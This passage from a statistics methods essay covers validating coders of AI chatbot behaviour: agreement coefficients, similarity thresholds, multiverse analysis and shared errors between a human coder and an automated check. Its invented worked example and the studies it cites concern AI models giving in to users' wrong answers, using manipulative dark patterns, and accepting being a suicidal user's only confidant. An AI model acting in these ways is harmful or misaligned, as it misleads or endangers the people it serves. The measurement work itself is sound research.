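*What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* used such a sample to check its LLM coder. In the study, a simulated user disclosed suicidal thoughts to 17 chatbots and then turned down their suggestions to seek outside help. The researchers drew 32 replies from each of three groups that the LLM coder had labelled as showing uncommon behaviours: admitting the chatbot's limits, accepting the user's wish to talk only to the chatbot, and advising the user to move away from anything they could use to harm themselves. They added 15 random replies from the rest. One team member used 11 of the 111 replies for training, then coded the other 100 without seeing the LLM's codes or the chatbots'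 names. The researchers state that their agreement figures describe a sample enriched for difficult cases. Because the LLM coder's labels determined the groups, the sample may also contain too few cases that the coder missed.

The researchers analysed only the ten codes with a kappa above 0.60, which ranged from 0.68 to 0.88. The codes they dropped included the kind of help a reply recommended (0.54) and whether the chatbot accepted being the user's only confidant (0.28). Rarity can't explain the 0.28, because the sample deliberately included many replies that the LLM had given that label. The LLM and the person must have understood the category differently.

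Dropping such codes is better than publishing rates nobody can interpret, but it means the paper's pooled figure of 90.9 percent (901 agreements in 991 judgements) covers only the ten codes that passed.

Comparing each kappa with a cut-off also ignores its margin of error. The lowest passing kappa, 0.68, was for whether a chatbot presented itself as the user's source of support. With 99 judgements, the usual formula gives an interval of roughly 0.54 to 0.82, so the true value could well be below the cut-off. The study uses this code to support its finding that chatbots that gave up on referrals sooner more often presented themselves as the user's support. Another model, Claude Opus 5, recoded a separate set of 200 replies and found the behaviour in 14.5 percent of them, compared with 35.0 percent for the study's coder, although 69 of its outputs were unreadable.

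A high kappa can be just as sensitive to a single disagreement. The LLM and the person agreed on 99 of 100 replies about whether the chatbot asked what was keeping the user from seeking help, with a kappa of 0.88. Those figures are consistent with both marking the same four replies and only one of them marking a fifth. One more disagreement would have lowered kappa to between 0.74 and 0.79.

### Where "substantial" comes from

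The cut-off of 0.60 comes from a scale that J. Richard Landis and Gary Koch published in 1977. On that scale, a kappa from 0.41 to 0.60 is "moderate", from 0.61 to 0.80 is "substantial" and anything higher is "almost perfect". *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026), a guide to agreement measures for language data, notes that these thresholds are not universally accepted and cites critics who find fixed thresholds too rigid for complex or subjective tasks.

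Researchers now apply the same words to other coefficients. *RupeeBias* calls its PABAK values "almost perfect" on this scale. In the invented study, the regex's agreement with the coder would be "moderate" by kappa and "substantial" by PABAK or AC1.

The difference can be much larger. *AnyGroundBench* (2026), a benchmark for finding events in videos, had a second annotator repeat its quality-control decisions. For the surgical videos, the two annotators agreed 83 percent of the time, with an AC1 of 0.782, which is substantial on the paper's scale. If each decision was either accept or reject, these figures imply chance agreement of about 0.22 under AC1 and 0.78 under kappa. Kappa would then be roughly (0.83 − 0.78) / (1 − 0.78), or a little over 0.2, near the bottom of the scale.

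Benchmarks for kappa between two human readers don't carry over to a person and a regex. Two readers with the same codebook are attempting the same task, so a low kappa suggests an unclear definition, a careless reader or replies that are hard to judge. A regex only matches a few phrases. If the AI often gives in without using them, even a perfect coder would get a low kappa with the regex. A coder who had slipped into marking every apology as giving in could get a high kappa if the regex matches apologies.

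The regex therefore needs its own benchmark. The researcher can run it on other replies that a careful second person has labelled. If its kappa with that person is also about 0.46, the invented coder's result is about what good labels would produce. If it is 0.75, the 0.46 is a reason to reread the disagreements. This comparison is a rough guide, because it requires similar prevalence in the two sets and because the second person's labels may be unusual. In the study of gossip among AI agents, for instance, the same LLM judge agreed much better with one annotator than with the other.

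### The minimum report

James cites a review of 591 language datasets that found many papers reporting kappa-type figures without taking account of class imbalance or sample size. Readers can check both if the researcher publishes the counts. For the invented regex, a minimum report would include:

- The full table: 24 replies that both marked, 16 that only the coder marked, 20 that only the regex marked and 140 that neither marked. Readers can calculate any coefficient they prefer from these. A similarity check needs such a table for each threshold.
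- Prevalence according to each source: 20 percent for the coder and 22 percent for the regex, with the 80 percent that an always-"no" check would reach.
- An interval for each main figure: 76 to 87 percent for agreement, and about 0.31 to 0.61 for kappa. The kappa interval is wide enough to include both "fair" and "substantial".
- Separate figures for every category, including any that the researcher dropped and the rule for dropping them, and for model A and model B.
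- The sampling method: here, all 200 replies. If the researcher had chosen replies by the coder's labels or the regex's matches, the report would also need the number drawn from each group and the size of each group, so that readers could reweight the table.

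## Varying the similarity threshold

Comparing the regex with the coder took one table, but a similarity check produces a different table at each threshold. Readers who see only one of these tables can't tell whether agreement with the coder depends on the threshold.

A threshold sensitivity analysis has three steps:

1. Fix the range in advance. Before comparing any scores with the coder's labels, write down the lowest and highest thresholds to try and the step between them.
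2. Recompute the check's labels at each threshold.
3. For each threshold, report how well the check agrees with the coder, and work out the study's main result from the check's labels.

Varying the similarity threshold can affect the agreement between the check and the coder's labels, and whether the check also shows model A giving in more often than model B. It doesn't affect the coder's counts, which are 26 for A and 14 for B.

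The range of thresholds should be wide enough for the check to fail somewhere, since almost any check will look stable between 0.49 and 0.51. One way to choose the range is to score replies from outside the 200, then start at the threshold where the check marks about half of them and end where it marks almost none.

### Four thresholds in the invented study

Suppose the researcher chose similarity thresholds of 0.40, 0.50, 0.60 and 0.70. The counts are invented, and precision and recall are calculated with the coder's labels as the reference.

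| Threshold | Both yes | Check only | Coder only | Both no | Agreement | Kappa | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 36 | 64 | 4 | 96 | 66% | 0.32 | 36% | 90% |
| 0.50 | 30 | 24 | 10 | 136 | 83% | 0.53 | 56% | 75% |
| 0.60 | 16 | 6 | 24 | 154 | 85% | 0.44 | 73% | 40% |
| 0.70 | 4 | 0 | 36 | 160 | 82% | 0.15 | 100% | 10% |

Agreement is stable at 82 to 85 percent as the threshold rises from 0.50 to 0.70, but the check goes from finding 30 of the 40 replies the coder marked to finding only 4. The higher threshold loses 26 replies that both the coder and the check had marked, but it also removes 24 that only the check had marked, so the number of agreements falls only from 166 to 164. A check that always answered "no" would get 160. Kappa and recall both show that the check has almost stopped detecting the behaviour by 0.70.

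The check agrees moderately with the coder at thresholds of 0.50 and 0.60. Agreement falls below moderate at 0.40 because the check marks half of all replies, and at 0.70 because it marks almost none. Between 0.50 and 0.60, the check loses 14 of the 30 marks it shares with the coder, but steps of 0.10 are too coarse to show where. Steps of 0.02 would require no new scoring, since the scores already exist.

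The check's estimate of how often the models gave in depends heavily on the threshold. It is 50, 27, 11 and 2 percent at the four values, compared with the coder's 20 percent. At some threshold between 0.50 and 0.60, the check would mark about 40 replies and match the coder's rate. That match would be little evidence that the check and the coder agree, because moving the threshold can produce almost any rate, and the 40 replies might not be the ones the coder marked.

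To compare the gap between A and B, the researcher needs a separate table for each model at each threshold. The counts for both models combined only limit how large the gap can be. At 0.70, the check marks four replies, so it cannot show a gap of more than 4 points, even if all four came from A. Failing to reproduce the coder's 12-point gap at that threshold would therefore not be evidence against it.

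A similarity threshold can also affect some categories more than others. To remove repeat attempts, *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* merged conversations from the same user address when the words of their opening messages had a Jaccard index of at least 0.8. This removed 47 conversations, 20 of which had a misconception label, and 18 of those labels concerned internet access. According to the paper, its later analysis of repeated misconceptions therefore understates the difference between categories.

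### Choosing a threshold and testing it

If the researcher picks the 0.50 threshold because it has the highest kappa in the table, that kappa of 0.53 is partly a result of the selection. The researcher should instead choose the threshold using a development set, a separate collection of labelled replies. The main result is then the kappa at that threshold on the 200 replies, and the researcher uses the other thresholds to test how much the choice matters.

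*From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) presents a method that tries to detect when language models make things up. The method groups a model's answers by cosine similarity. The researchers selected the similarity threshold for each dataset on held-out data and fixed it before the evaluation.

Labelled data can also show how well the best threshold performs. *Context Selection for Hypothesis and Statistical Evidence Extraction from Full-Text Scientific Articles* (2026) chose 0.89 because F1 peaked there on a hand-labelled set, but the peak was only 0.72, so even the best threshold produced a fair number of errors. In one example, the annotator's hypothesis was about the effect of giving people an alternative option, while the extracted one was about their responses to political conspiracy statements. The pair scored 0.875, so it was correctly rejected at 0.89 but would have been accepted at 0.87.

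The term "threshold sensitivity analysis" can be confusing in published work. *Predicting Known Vulnerabilities from Attack Descriptions Using Sentence Transformers* (2026) uses it for trying many thresholds in order to select one. Testing whether a conclusion depends on the threshold also involves trying many, but selecting one doesn't show whether the conclusion would hold at the others.

Without labelled data, some researchers look for a range of thresholds over which the results stay flat. *An Approach for Embedding-Guided Function Reuse Detection in Embedded C Software* (2026) tries 200 thresholds for each encoder and takes the highest one that still yields the maximum number of accepted pairs. Within that flat range, four further compatibility tests determine which pairs are accepted, so the exact cosine cut-off matters little. The invented study has no such tests. Its agreement looks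 flat from 0.50 to 0.70 mainly because neither the coder nor the check marks most of the replies. Choosing the top of that range would set the threshold at 0.70, where the check finds 4 of the 40.

### Thresholds set by inspection

Researchers often set a threshold by reading examples. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From tools to thieves*, asked more than 12,000 Americans for a metaphor for how AI works. To remove answers that participants might have taken from ChatGPT, they collected 100 answers from ChatGPT, embedded both sets, and excluded any participant's answer whose cosine similarity to one of the 100 was above 0.85. This removed 276 answers and left 11,790. They chose 0.85 after manually inspecting how similar the texts were at different thresholds.

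One advantage of inspection is that someone has read the texts near the cut-off. Cheng and colleagues also chose their value by looking at the similarity of the texts, which is safer than choosing it based on the results. But another reader might have stopped at 0.80, and we can't tell from the chosen value how many more answers that would have removed. Some of those answers would probably have been genuine, since people and ChatGPT can both come up with a common metaphor such as a brain.

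The same study used another threshold chosen by inspection, 0.6, which probably matters more. A clustering program had left about 20 percent of the metaphors without a group. Cheng and colleagues assigned each of these to the most similar of 20 groups if its cosine similarity to the group's average embedding was above 0.6. Afterward, 10,629 of the 11,789 metaphors had a group, so this step placed roughly 1,200 of them. The smallest group, which compares AI to a thief, has only 57 members but was among the strongest predictors of attitudes to AI. A slightly different threshold probably wouldn't change the ranking of the most common metaphors much, but it could noticeably change a group that small.

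In the invented study, choosing the threshold by inspection would be riskier if the researcher could see the coder's labels. A threshold might then look right because it puts the coder's 40 replies on the correct side. A threshold fixed beforehand can still be poor, but the researcher hasn't fitted it to the labels it is supposed to check.

### The bias from reporting the best value

The agreement measured at any threshold depends partly on chance. The threshold with the highest agreement tends to be one where chance raised it, so reporting that figure will overstate agreement on average.

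Levis, Bhandari and colleagues (2024), in *Data-Driven Cutoff Selection for the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 Depression Screening Tool*, measured this bias for a questionnaire that flags people who score at or above a cut-off. They combined data on 44,503 people from 100 studies and treated them as a complete population, in which the best cut-off was 8. They then drew 1,000 random samples at each of four sizes and found the best cut-off in each. The best cut-off was the one with the highest sum of recall and specificity (the share of people without depression whom the questionnaire doesn't flag). The table compares average recall in the samples with recall in the population at a cut-off of 8.

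| People in each sample | Error in recall, best cut-off in the sample | Error in recall, cut-off fixed at 8 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | +6.4 points | −0.8 points |
| 200 | +4.9 points | +0.2 points |
| 500 | +2.2 points | +0.1 points |
| 1,000 | +1.8 points | −0.1 points |

In the samples of 100, the best cut-off ranged from 2 to 21, and it was 8 in only 17 percent of them. All the samples came from the same population, so the variation was due to chance. Levis and colleagues also cite a review of 172 studies of depression screening, in which the median sample had 194 people. In 76 percent of those studies, the best cut-off differed from the standard one, and in 40 percent of these the researchers recommended using their own.

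About 10 percent of the people in the combined data had depression, so a sample of 500 contains about 50 cases, close to the 40 marked replies in the invented study. This suggests a bias of a few points, but that estimate can't be used to correct the results, because similarity scores may be distributed very differently from questionnaire scores. Levis and colleagues recommend publishing the results for every cut-off, which a table like the one above does for the thresholds tried.

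### Precision-recall curves

A precision-recall curve shows the trade-off in more detail by plotting precision against recall at every threshold that changes a label. In the invented study, precision would be 36 percent at 90 percent recall, 56 percent at 75 percent recall, 73 percent at 40 percent recall and 100 percent at 10 percent recall. A check that marked replies at random would have a precision of about 20 percent at any recall, because the coder marked 20 percent of the replies. The curve's height above 20 percent shows how much the check improves on random marking.

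The better-known receiver operating characteristic (ROC) plot shows recall against the false positive rate, which here is the share of the coder's 160 unmarked replies that the check marks. Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015) warn in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot* that ROC plots can mislead readers when negative cases far outnumber positive ones. At a threshold of 0.50, the invented check has a false positive rate of only 15 percent (24 of 160), but those 24 replies are almost half of the 54 it marks.

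The difference grows as the behaviour becomes rarer. If the coder had marked 100 of 2,000 replies, and the check still had a recall of 75 percent and a false positive rate of 15 percent, it would mark 75 of the coder's 100 replies and 285 others. Its precision would fall from 56 to 21 percent, which would lower its point on the precision-recall plot but leave its point on the ROC plot unchanged.

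The researcher should mark the preselected threshold on the curve so readers can tell which point the study used. Separate curves for A and B would also show whether the check works equally well on both models' replies.

### When the reference labels change

So far, the same coder's labels have been the reference for every threshold. In *Where the Evidence Lives*, Ikeda and Ishikawa (2026) give an example of how much an estimate can depend on the reference. They built an AI companion called Lita, which nine colleagues used for about a month, and compared its descriptions of itself with the users' judgements and the system's records.

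Lita stored observations about itself, and its software was supposed to merge a new observation with an existing one that was similar enough. It never merged any, because the similarity test required at least three shared words but separated words at spaces, which the Japanese observations didn't contain. Ikeda and Ishikawa therefore estimated how many of the 184 observations a working test would have merged.

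The merge rate from a simple check based on shared three-character sequences was very sensitive to the threshold, falling from 10.3 percent at a cosine of 0.40 to 1.1 percent at 0.50. Ikeda and Ishikawa also had GPT-4o judge whether a new observation would add anything to a stored one, which gave a merge rate of 25.5 percent.

To test GPT-4o's judgements, two members of the research team independently judged 100 pairs of observations by the same criterion, without seeing its answers. The kappa between them was only 0.02. Ikeda and Ishikawa then used the human labels to estimate GPT-4o's error rates and recalculated the merge rate.

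| Human reference | Pairs GPT-4o wrongly kept separate, as a share of those it kept separate | Estimated merge rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both people, where they agreed (58 pairs) | 4.9% | 37.5% | 22.0–55.7% |
| Coder A alone (100 pairs) | 25.0% | 63.0% | 53.3–69.0% |
| Coder B alone (100 pairs) | 13.3% | 52.2% | 39.1–60.9% |

Changing the reference moved the estimate from what the paper calls roughly a third to between half and three fifths. The errors in the second column have a large effect because GPT-4o kept 93 percent of all pairs separate. The consensus is not necessarily the safest reference, because it leaves out the 42 pairs on which the two people disagreed, and the calculation assumes that GPT-4o was just as accurate on those. With a kappa near zero, it is hard to argue that any of the three estimates is right.

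The wording of the criterion mattered too. Ikeda and Ishikawa tried three versions on the fifteen most similar pairs, and GPT-4o would have merged 100, 6.7 and 40 percent of them. They adopted the third version and reported all three results. Only under the third version did merges become more common as embedding similarity rose, which counted partly in its favour. That is sensible for a merging rule, but it also means that a similarity check could no longer independently support GPT-4o's judgements.

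A threshold sensitivity analysis would miss problems with the reference or the wording, because both stay the same when the threshold changes. In the invented study, it can show whether a conclusion depends on one cut-off and at which thresholds the check stops working. It cannot show whether the coder is right, because all four rows use the coder's labels. It also cannot show whether the encoder measures giving in or just something that accompanies it. The results might also change with a different prototype, unit or codebook.

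### Multiverse analysis

Multiverse analysis varies several of these choices together. The researcher lists the defensible options for each decision, removes combinations that make no sense, and runs the analysis with every remaining combination. *Making Uncertainty Visible* (Linde, Sun and colleagues, 2026) does this for three published social science studies.

One of the studies found that news outlets cover China more when their country imports more from it. The original researchers counted an article as covering China if it contained at least one of four keywords. Linde and colleagues also tried requiring ten matches and varied five other decisions, which gave 144 combinations. Some models failed to run, but all those that ran gave positive estimates. Nearly all the uncertainty intervals that included zero came from analyses that used exports instead of imports and required ten matches.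 Varying only the keyword threshold would have missed most of these cases.

Another study had found that children with similar levels of helpful behaviour were more likely to spend time together. Only 47 of 324 combinations clearly supported this. The measure of similarity made the most difference. The original measure was the absolute difference between two children's scores, and 41 of the 162 combinations that used it supported the finding, compared with 6 of the 162 that used the squared difference.

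The third study is closest to behavioural coding. It used the language model with the highest F1 to label sentences by German politicians, and found that politicians from left-leaning parties more often expressed communion, a trait that covers warmth towards others. Linde and colleagues repeated the analysis with 960 combinations of algorithm, training data and sample. The direction of the result mostly stayed the same, but its size varied with the algorithm. Some language models also failed to label many sentences, and did so more often for some parties than for others. This could bias a comparison between parties, just as uneven coding errors could bias the comparison between A and B.

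A multiverse analysis of the invented study might combine the four thresholds with two encoders, two prototypes and two units of text (the whole reply or its best-matching sentence). The researcher would report the gap between A and B for each of the 4 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 32 combinations.

The share of combinations that show a gap can be misleading because it depends on which options the researcher includes. Linde and colleagues give the example of calculating an average from a billion observations a million times, leaving out a different observation near the average each time. The results would be almost identical, but they wouldn't show how the average responds to choices that matter. Conversely, including many poor combinations can make a sound result look fragile.

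Linde and colleagues follow a framework by Marco Del Giudice and Steven Gangestad, which puts options in the same multiverse only if they are about equally good. Thresholds of 0.48 and 0.52 probably qualify, but 0.70 doesn't if the check misses most cases in the development set at that threshold. The researcher should still report 0.70 in the threshold table, to show where the check fails, but leave its eight combinations out of the multiverse. Linde and colleagues recommend registering the options in advance, because selecting them gives the researcher another chance to influence the result. They also prefer a small set of important choices to a huge one.

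All these combinations use the same 200 labels from one coder. The researcher can vary the labels a little by adding the two recounts from the coding stage, one with every borderline case marked as giving in and one with none, which triples the number of combinations. But a reply that the coder confidently misread isn't a borderline case, so it has the same wrong label in every combination.

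## When the coder and the automated check make the same mistake

The automated check is supposed to show that such confident misreadings are rare. The argument is that if the coder and the check make unrelated errors, they will seldom both mislabel the same reply, so a label they agree on is probably right.

The argument assumes conditional independence, which means that among replies with the same true label, the regex is equally likely to be wrong whether the coder is right or wrong. Pairing a person with a program doesn't guarantee this, because the same word can lead both to the wrong label.

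Testing the premise that errors are independent requires true labels. *AI Watchdog* (2026) comes close to having them, because an AI wrote its test conversations to a script. Of 150 sampled turns, 51 were scripted to contain a manipulative "dark pattern". The two lead authors judged the turns independently. Each confirmed a dark pattern in 45 of the 51, and both confirmed 40. If their errors were independent, the expected overlap would be 51 × (45/51)² = 39.7, so the result fits the premise well. But each coder missed only six turns, too few to rule out a moderate link between their errors.

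### The true labels in the invented study

A real study with a lone coder has no such labels. Frantzi and colleagues, for instance, call their primary researcher's coding an informed reference standard and not an objective truth. In the invented study we can simply fix the truth. Fifteen of A's replies and 15 of B's give in. (These numbers replace the 20 per model supposed earlier to illustrate uneven errors.)

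| | Model A | Model B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replies that give in | 15 | 15 | 30 |
| Marked correctly by the coder | 14 | 13 | 27 |
| Missed by the coder | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Marked wrongly by the coder | 12 | 1 | 13 |
| All the coder's marks | 26 | 14 | 40 |
| Regex matches | 32 | 12 | 44 |

Models A and B don't differ. The coder found a 12-point gap almost entirely because they mislabelled 12 of A's replies that apologised but kept the correct answer. They made the same mistake on only one of B's replies. The regex looks for apologies, so it shows a larger gap of 20 points and seems to confirm the coder's result.

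The next table splits the 200 replies by whether the coder and the regex marked them.

| Marked by | Replies | Give in | Coder is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 24 | 11 | 11 |
| Coder only | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| Regex only | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| Neither | 140 | 3 | 137 |

The coder labels 184 replies correctly (92 percent) and the regex 148 (74 percent). The regex gives the same wrong label on all 16 replies the coder gets wrong. It matches all 13 replies the coder marked wrongly, but only 11 of the 27 the coder marked correctly.

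A regex match is a reason to doubt the coder's mark. Without the regex, a mark has a 68 percent chance of being right (27/40), but with a match, the chance is only 46 percent (11/24). If the coder's and the regex's errors had been independent, a match would have raised the chance to about 80 percent.

For yes-or-no labels, the coder and the regex disagree exactly where one of them is wrong and the other isn't:

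disagreements = coder's errors + regex's errors − 2 × shared errors

Here the number of disagreements is 16 + 52 − 2 × 16 = 36, which gives the same 82 percent agreement as before. The coder wrongly marks 13 of the 170 replies that hold firm, and the regex wrongly marks 33. If their errors were independent within each group of replies, they would share 13 × 33/170 = 2.5 false marks on average. The coder misses 3 of the 30 replies that give in, and the regex misses 19, so they would share 3 × 19/30 = 1.9 misses on average. With about four shared errors instead of 16, there would be about 59 disagreements, and agreement would be about 70 percent. Kappa would be about 0.11 instead of 0.46.

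Suppose the coder corrects all 16 errors. Agreement with the regex falls from 82 to 74 percent, and kappa from 0.46 to 0.14. A researcher who revised the codebook until agreement improved would be making the labels less accurate.

Another possible safeguard is to check whether the conclusion holds when automated labels replace the human ones. *Playing Against the Machine* (2026) ran its central analyses with both sets of labels for communication between players in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. On held-out episodes, a set of written rules matched the adjudicated human labels on players' strategies 87.4 percent of the time (kappa 0.76). Before adjudication, the two human coders had agreed 77.3 percent of the time (kappa 0.60). Rerunning the analyses is a good test of whether differences between the two codings matter, but it can't detect an error that both contain. The invented study would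 pass this test because A gives in more often than B under both the coder's labels and the regex's.

### What ties the errors together

In the invented study, one researcher wrote the codebook, coded the replies and chose the phrases for the regex to match. Someone who sees apologies as a kind of surrender will code them that way and put "sorry" on the list of phrases.

*The As-If Machine* (Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports data on what happens when one rater also writes the automated coder's instructions. Participants in two experiments did an exercise meant to make a policy issue feel personally close. About half wrote a story with an AI, and the rest read an existing one. The researchers coded participants' survey answers, not AI replies, to find out whose views had been settled before the exercise. Two raters drafted a codebook together and practised on three sets of 20 answers.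 Rater A then adapted the codebook into a prompt for GPT-4.1-mini. Both raters and the model labelled 200 new answers, and the raters saw neither the model's labels nor each other's.

| Pair | Kappa, all 200 | Disagreements, all 200 | Kappa, random 100 | Disagreements, random 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater A and Rater B | 0.83 | 15 | 0.80 | 4 |
| LLM and Rater A | 0.91 | 8 | 0.71 | 5 |
| LLM and Rater B | 0.80 | 17 | 0.66 | 7 |

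The LLM agreed more with rater A, who wrote its prompt, than with rater B (0.91 versus 0.80). The evidence that authorship caused this is suggestive at best, because the 95 percent intervals overlap (0.83 to 0.96 for A and 0.71 to 0.89 for B). Most of the difference comes from the 100 answers outside the random set, where the LLM disagreed with A three times and with B ten times. The researchers had chosen these answers partly by their labels from a draft prompt, to include enough positive cases. Ashkinaze and colleagues warn that this selection can inflate agreement with the LLM, but it isn't obvious why it would do so more for A than for B.

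Rater A may also have been the more careful reader. To separate the two explanations, Rater B could write a second prompt from the same codebook. If authorship is the cause, the labels from that prompt should agree more with B's. A lone researcher who writes the prompt and codes the test set would see only a figure like the 0.91.

A coder and its check can also make the same mistake because they work from the same written definitions. *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* copied the definitions on the human coder's sheet word for word from the LLM coder's prompt. That is the right way to test whether the LLM follows the definitions, but any fault in a definition then affects both coders. The human coder could also leave a field blank when unsure, so some of the hardest judgements may be missing from the comparison.

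Parikh describes a similar problem among human coders. Their agreement rose to 0.79 on Krippendorff's alpha, another chance-corrected coefficient, but Parikh says this largely measures how consistent one person's rulings were. Parikh also gave an LLM a one-sentence description of the study and had it develop codes from the same 40 transcripts. It arrived at all 17 of Parikh's codes for how models hold their position or give in. That is mildly reassuring, although the LLM proposed 34 categories in all, and the description had already indicated what Parikh was looking for.

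Tuning a check to match the coder's labels can make it repeat the coder's mistakes. *From Tool to Teammate* (2026) revised a labelling prompt 21 times against the same 80 sessions of educational dialogue. Out of concern about overfitting, the paper then had three AI coding agents start again from scratch, each told to find the category with the lowest kappa, study the disagreements and improve the prompt. Fresh starts can show whether one agent's quirks produced the result. However, every agent was still trying to maximise agreement with the existing labels, and reproducing a wrong label raises kappa as much as reproducing a right one. A prototype averaged from the invented coder's 40 marks has the same defect, since 13 of the 40 would be apologies that kept the answer.

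An embedding check written separately may still respond to the same surface cues. *Towards Operational Validation of LLM-Agent Social Simulations* (2025) compared similarity scores from all-MiniLM-L6-v2 with human ratings of sentence pairs. Human raters typically judged pairs with a cosine between 0.6 and 0.7 to be "roughly equivalent", with some important differences. In a thread from the paper's simulated forum, pairs of posts that shared words like "creators" and "government" scored 0.72 to 0.73, and pairs with little thematic overlap scored 0.45 to 0.50. "You're right to question it, and I apologise, but it's 7" shares much of its wording with "You're right, I apologise, it's 8", so a researcher who added a similarity check to the regex might only be detecting apologies by a second method.

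### When the second opinion is another language model

*Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (2026) lists several reasons to expect language models' errors to depend on one another: shared training text, benchmarks, synthetic data, distillation (training one model on another's outputs) and alignment procedures.

Kohli (2026) measured this dependence in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*. Nine models from seven families read 1,000 pairs of sentences and judged whether one sentence follows from the other, contradicts it or does neither. The majority answer of 100 human annotators counted as correct. All nine models were wrong on 51 pairs, but fewer than one would be expected if their errors had been independent. The models all gave the same answer on 319 pairs and were right on 90.9 percent of them, compared with the 99.99 percent expected under independence.

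Kohli converts the average correlation between the models' errors, r, into a number of independent votes:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

With k = 9 models and r = 0.391, the panel is worth about 2.2 independent votes. It was right on 72.0 percent of items, compared with 71.8 percent for the best single model. Shared difficulty explained only 7 to 14 percent of the panel's shortfall, depending on how finely Kohli grouped the items. However, a third of the items came from those that most divided the annotators, so some of the shared "errors" may be defensible minority readings.

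In the invented study, the correlation between the coder's errors and the regex's is about 0.50, so the formula gives 2 / 1.5 = 1.3 votes. Even this overstates what the regex adds, because the formula assumes the two are equally accurate.

Cox (2026), in *Dialogical Reasoning Across AI Architectures*, relied on agreement between three copies of one model. Cox had Claude, Gemini and GPT-4o debate Cox's own proposal for AI alignment. In each of six conditions, one model defended the proposal and another criticised it. Claude also acted as the Monitor, rating every exchange for argument quality, intellectual honesty, depth and progress. To check Claude in this role, Cox gave three instances of it the same dialogue excerpt. All three identified escalating objections as the main dynamic, and Cox took this to justify using a single Monitor.

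The result shows that Claude's reading of one excerpt was stable, much as a coder's would be if they gave the same reply the same label three times. If three copies share every error, they count as one independent vote, while three models from different families, with the average correlation Kohli found, would count as about 1.7.

Other features of the study make an independent Monitor more important. Claude was one of the debaters in four of the six conditions, so it rated exchanges that included its own arguments. The ratings also informed later turns, so a misjudgement could affect the dialogue itself. Cox credits Claude with helping to design the experiment, analyse the results and write the paper. The counts of terms and message lengths don't depend on the Monitor, but the claims about the dialogues' quality are harder to separate from Claude's judgement. Cox acknowledges that no expert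 has yet evaluated the dialogues and suggests trying a different model as Monitor, which would take little work because there are only 36 assessments to repeat.

*Same violence, different answer* (2026), which studied how AI systems in nine languages respond to women who describe coercive control, made its check more independent of the first coding. Two systems from different developers did that coding, so that neither could favour its own developer's replies. Native speakers with experience in gender-based violence then coded about 15 percent of the replies without knowing which system had written them or how the other human coders had labelled them. The kappas between the models' codes and the human consensus ranged from 0.71, for countering self-blame, to 0.99. The models and the human coders used the same codebook, though, so their agreement doesn't test its definitions.

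Even two different models can share a preconception. *Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community* (2026), a study of identity claims by AI agents on Moltbook, used two LLM coders and recomputed its results with each coder's labels. For legal and governance topics, the odds ratio fell from 5.90 to 3.00 and was no longer statistically significant. For recognition of status, it fell only from 4.86 to 4.23. The paper calls this comparison "a consistency check, not a validity check". It cautions that even the result that held up could reflect a shared preconception, because LLMs trained on safety-flavoured discussions might link status recognition with threat.

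### Auditing agreements as well as disagreements

If both sources are meant to label the same thing, a disagreement shows that at least one label is wrong, but it doesn't show which one. A weak check will often disagree with correct labels. In the invented study, the coder is right in all 36 disagreements, so a researcher who reread only those would conclude that the coder never makes mistakes.

The researcher therefore also has to read replies on which the coder and the automated check agree. The 24 replies that both marked are few enough to read in full, though a random sample of 12 would also reveal the problem, because only 11 of the 24 marks are right. The 140 replies that neither marked are harder to audit because they contain only three missed cases. A random sample of 30 would include at least one of them only about half the time.

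Markelius and colleagues read the passages where the human and LLM labels were most alike, as well as those where they were least alike, for a similar reason. They wanted to know whether labels that looked alike represented different things.

Rereading the 24 replies with the same idea of what counts as giving in would probably reproduce the same 13 errors. A better check asks a question that doesn't involve the suspected cue. Here, the researcher can hide the labels and record each reply's final answer. A reply to the 7-or-8 question that ends with "7" is not a case of giving in, however many apologies it contains. A colleague can record the answers without learning what the study is about.

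*EduBehaviors* (Bernado, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) turns this approach into a general method for coding educational dialogue. It breaks a category into small true-or-false statements, such as "utterance asks a question", which a rule combines into a label. If a reviewer accepts all the statements about an utterance but disputes its label, the definition is wrong. If a statement is wrong, the annotator made the error. For giving in, the statements might be "the reply apologises", "the reply endorses the user's answer" and "the reply ends with the correct answer". If the coder made the 13 wrong marks by counting any apology as giving in, the error would be in the rule, since all the statements would be correct.

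Bernado and colleagues also have several LLMs annotate each statement, and they flag statements with low agreement for rewriting or removal. They warn that the models may share systematic errors. High agreement is therefore a much weaker reason to trust a statement than low agreement is to distrust it.

Disagreement can also show where a codebook is hard to apply. In *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (2026), which audits an AI agent that guides people through reflection, the two human coders agreed least on the code "challenge". The choice of LLM annotator also made the most difference for that code.

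An audit should look for errors that are mostly of one kind or that cluster together. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) tested a judge that checked 180 responses against ten-item checklists. The judge marked 10.4 percent of absent items as present and 0.1 percent of present items as absent. Five of the 130 checklist items accounted for 25 of its 85 errors. A standard reliability coefficient, which measures how consistently the checklist items vary together, did not reveal the problem, because it was 0.522 for the judge's verdicts and 0.523 for the correct ones. The invented coder's errors are also mostly of one kind, with 13 false marks and three misses, and sorting the marked replies by whether they apologise would show the pattern.

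When an audit finds such a fault, the researcher may have to drop the category. *One Tool, One Taste?* (2026), which used AI to code how students built websites with an AI tool, found in spot checks that the AI applied the "discovery" label too often, so it did not report that label's counts. Human coders had reached a kappa of 0.74 on a related scheme in an earlier study, but that was little evidence of how the AI would apply this label.

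Some links between the coder and the check are easier to prevent than to find afterwards. *Do LLM Embedding Spaces Recover Expert Structure?* (2026) compares embeddings with human judgements about mental-health symptoms, and it addresses the objection that one author's coding is not an expert reference. Two annotators, one with a background in computational linguistics and the other in clinical psychology, each made 392 yes-or-no judgements. Neither saw the other's answers or the embedding results. They agreed on 94.1 percent (kappa 0.81), and a third reviewer settled the rest. Hiding the embedding results matters because an annotator who knows them may resolve doubtful cases to match them, which is again observer bias, but about the check rather than the models.

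### Checking what the measure should not match

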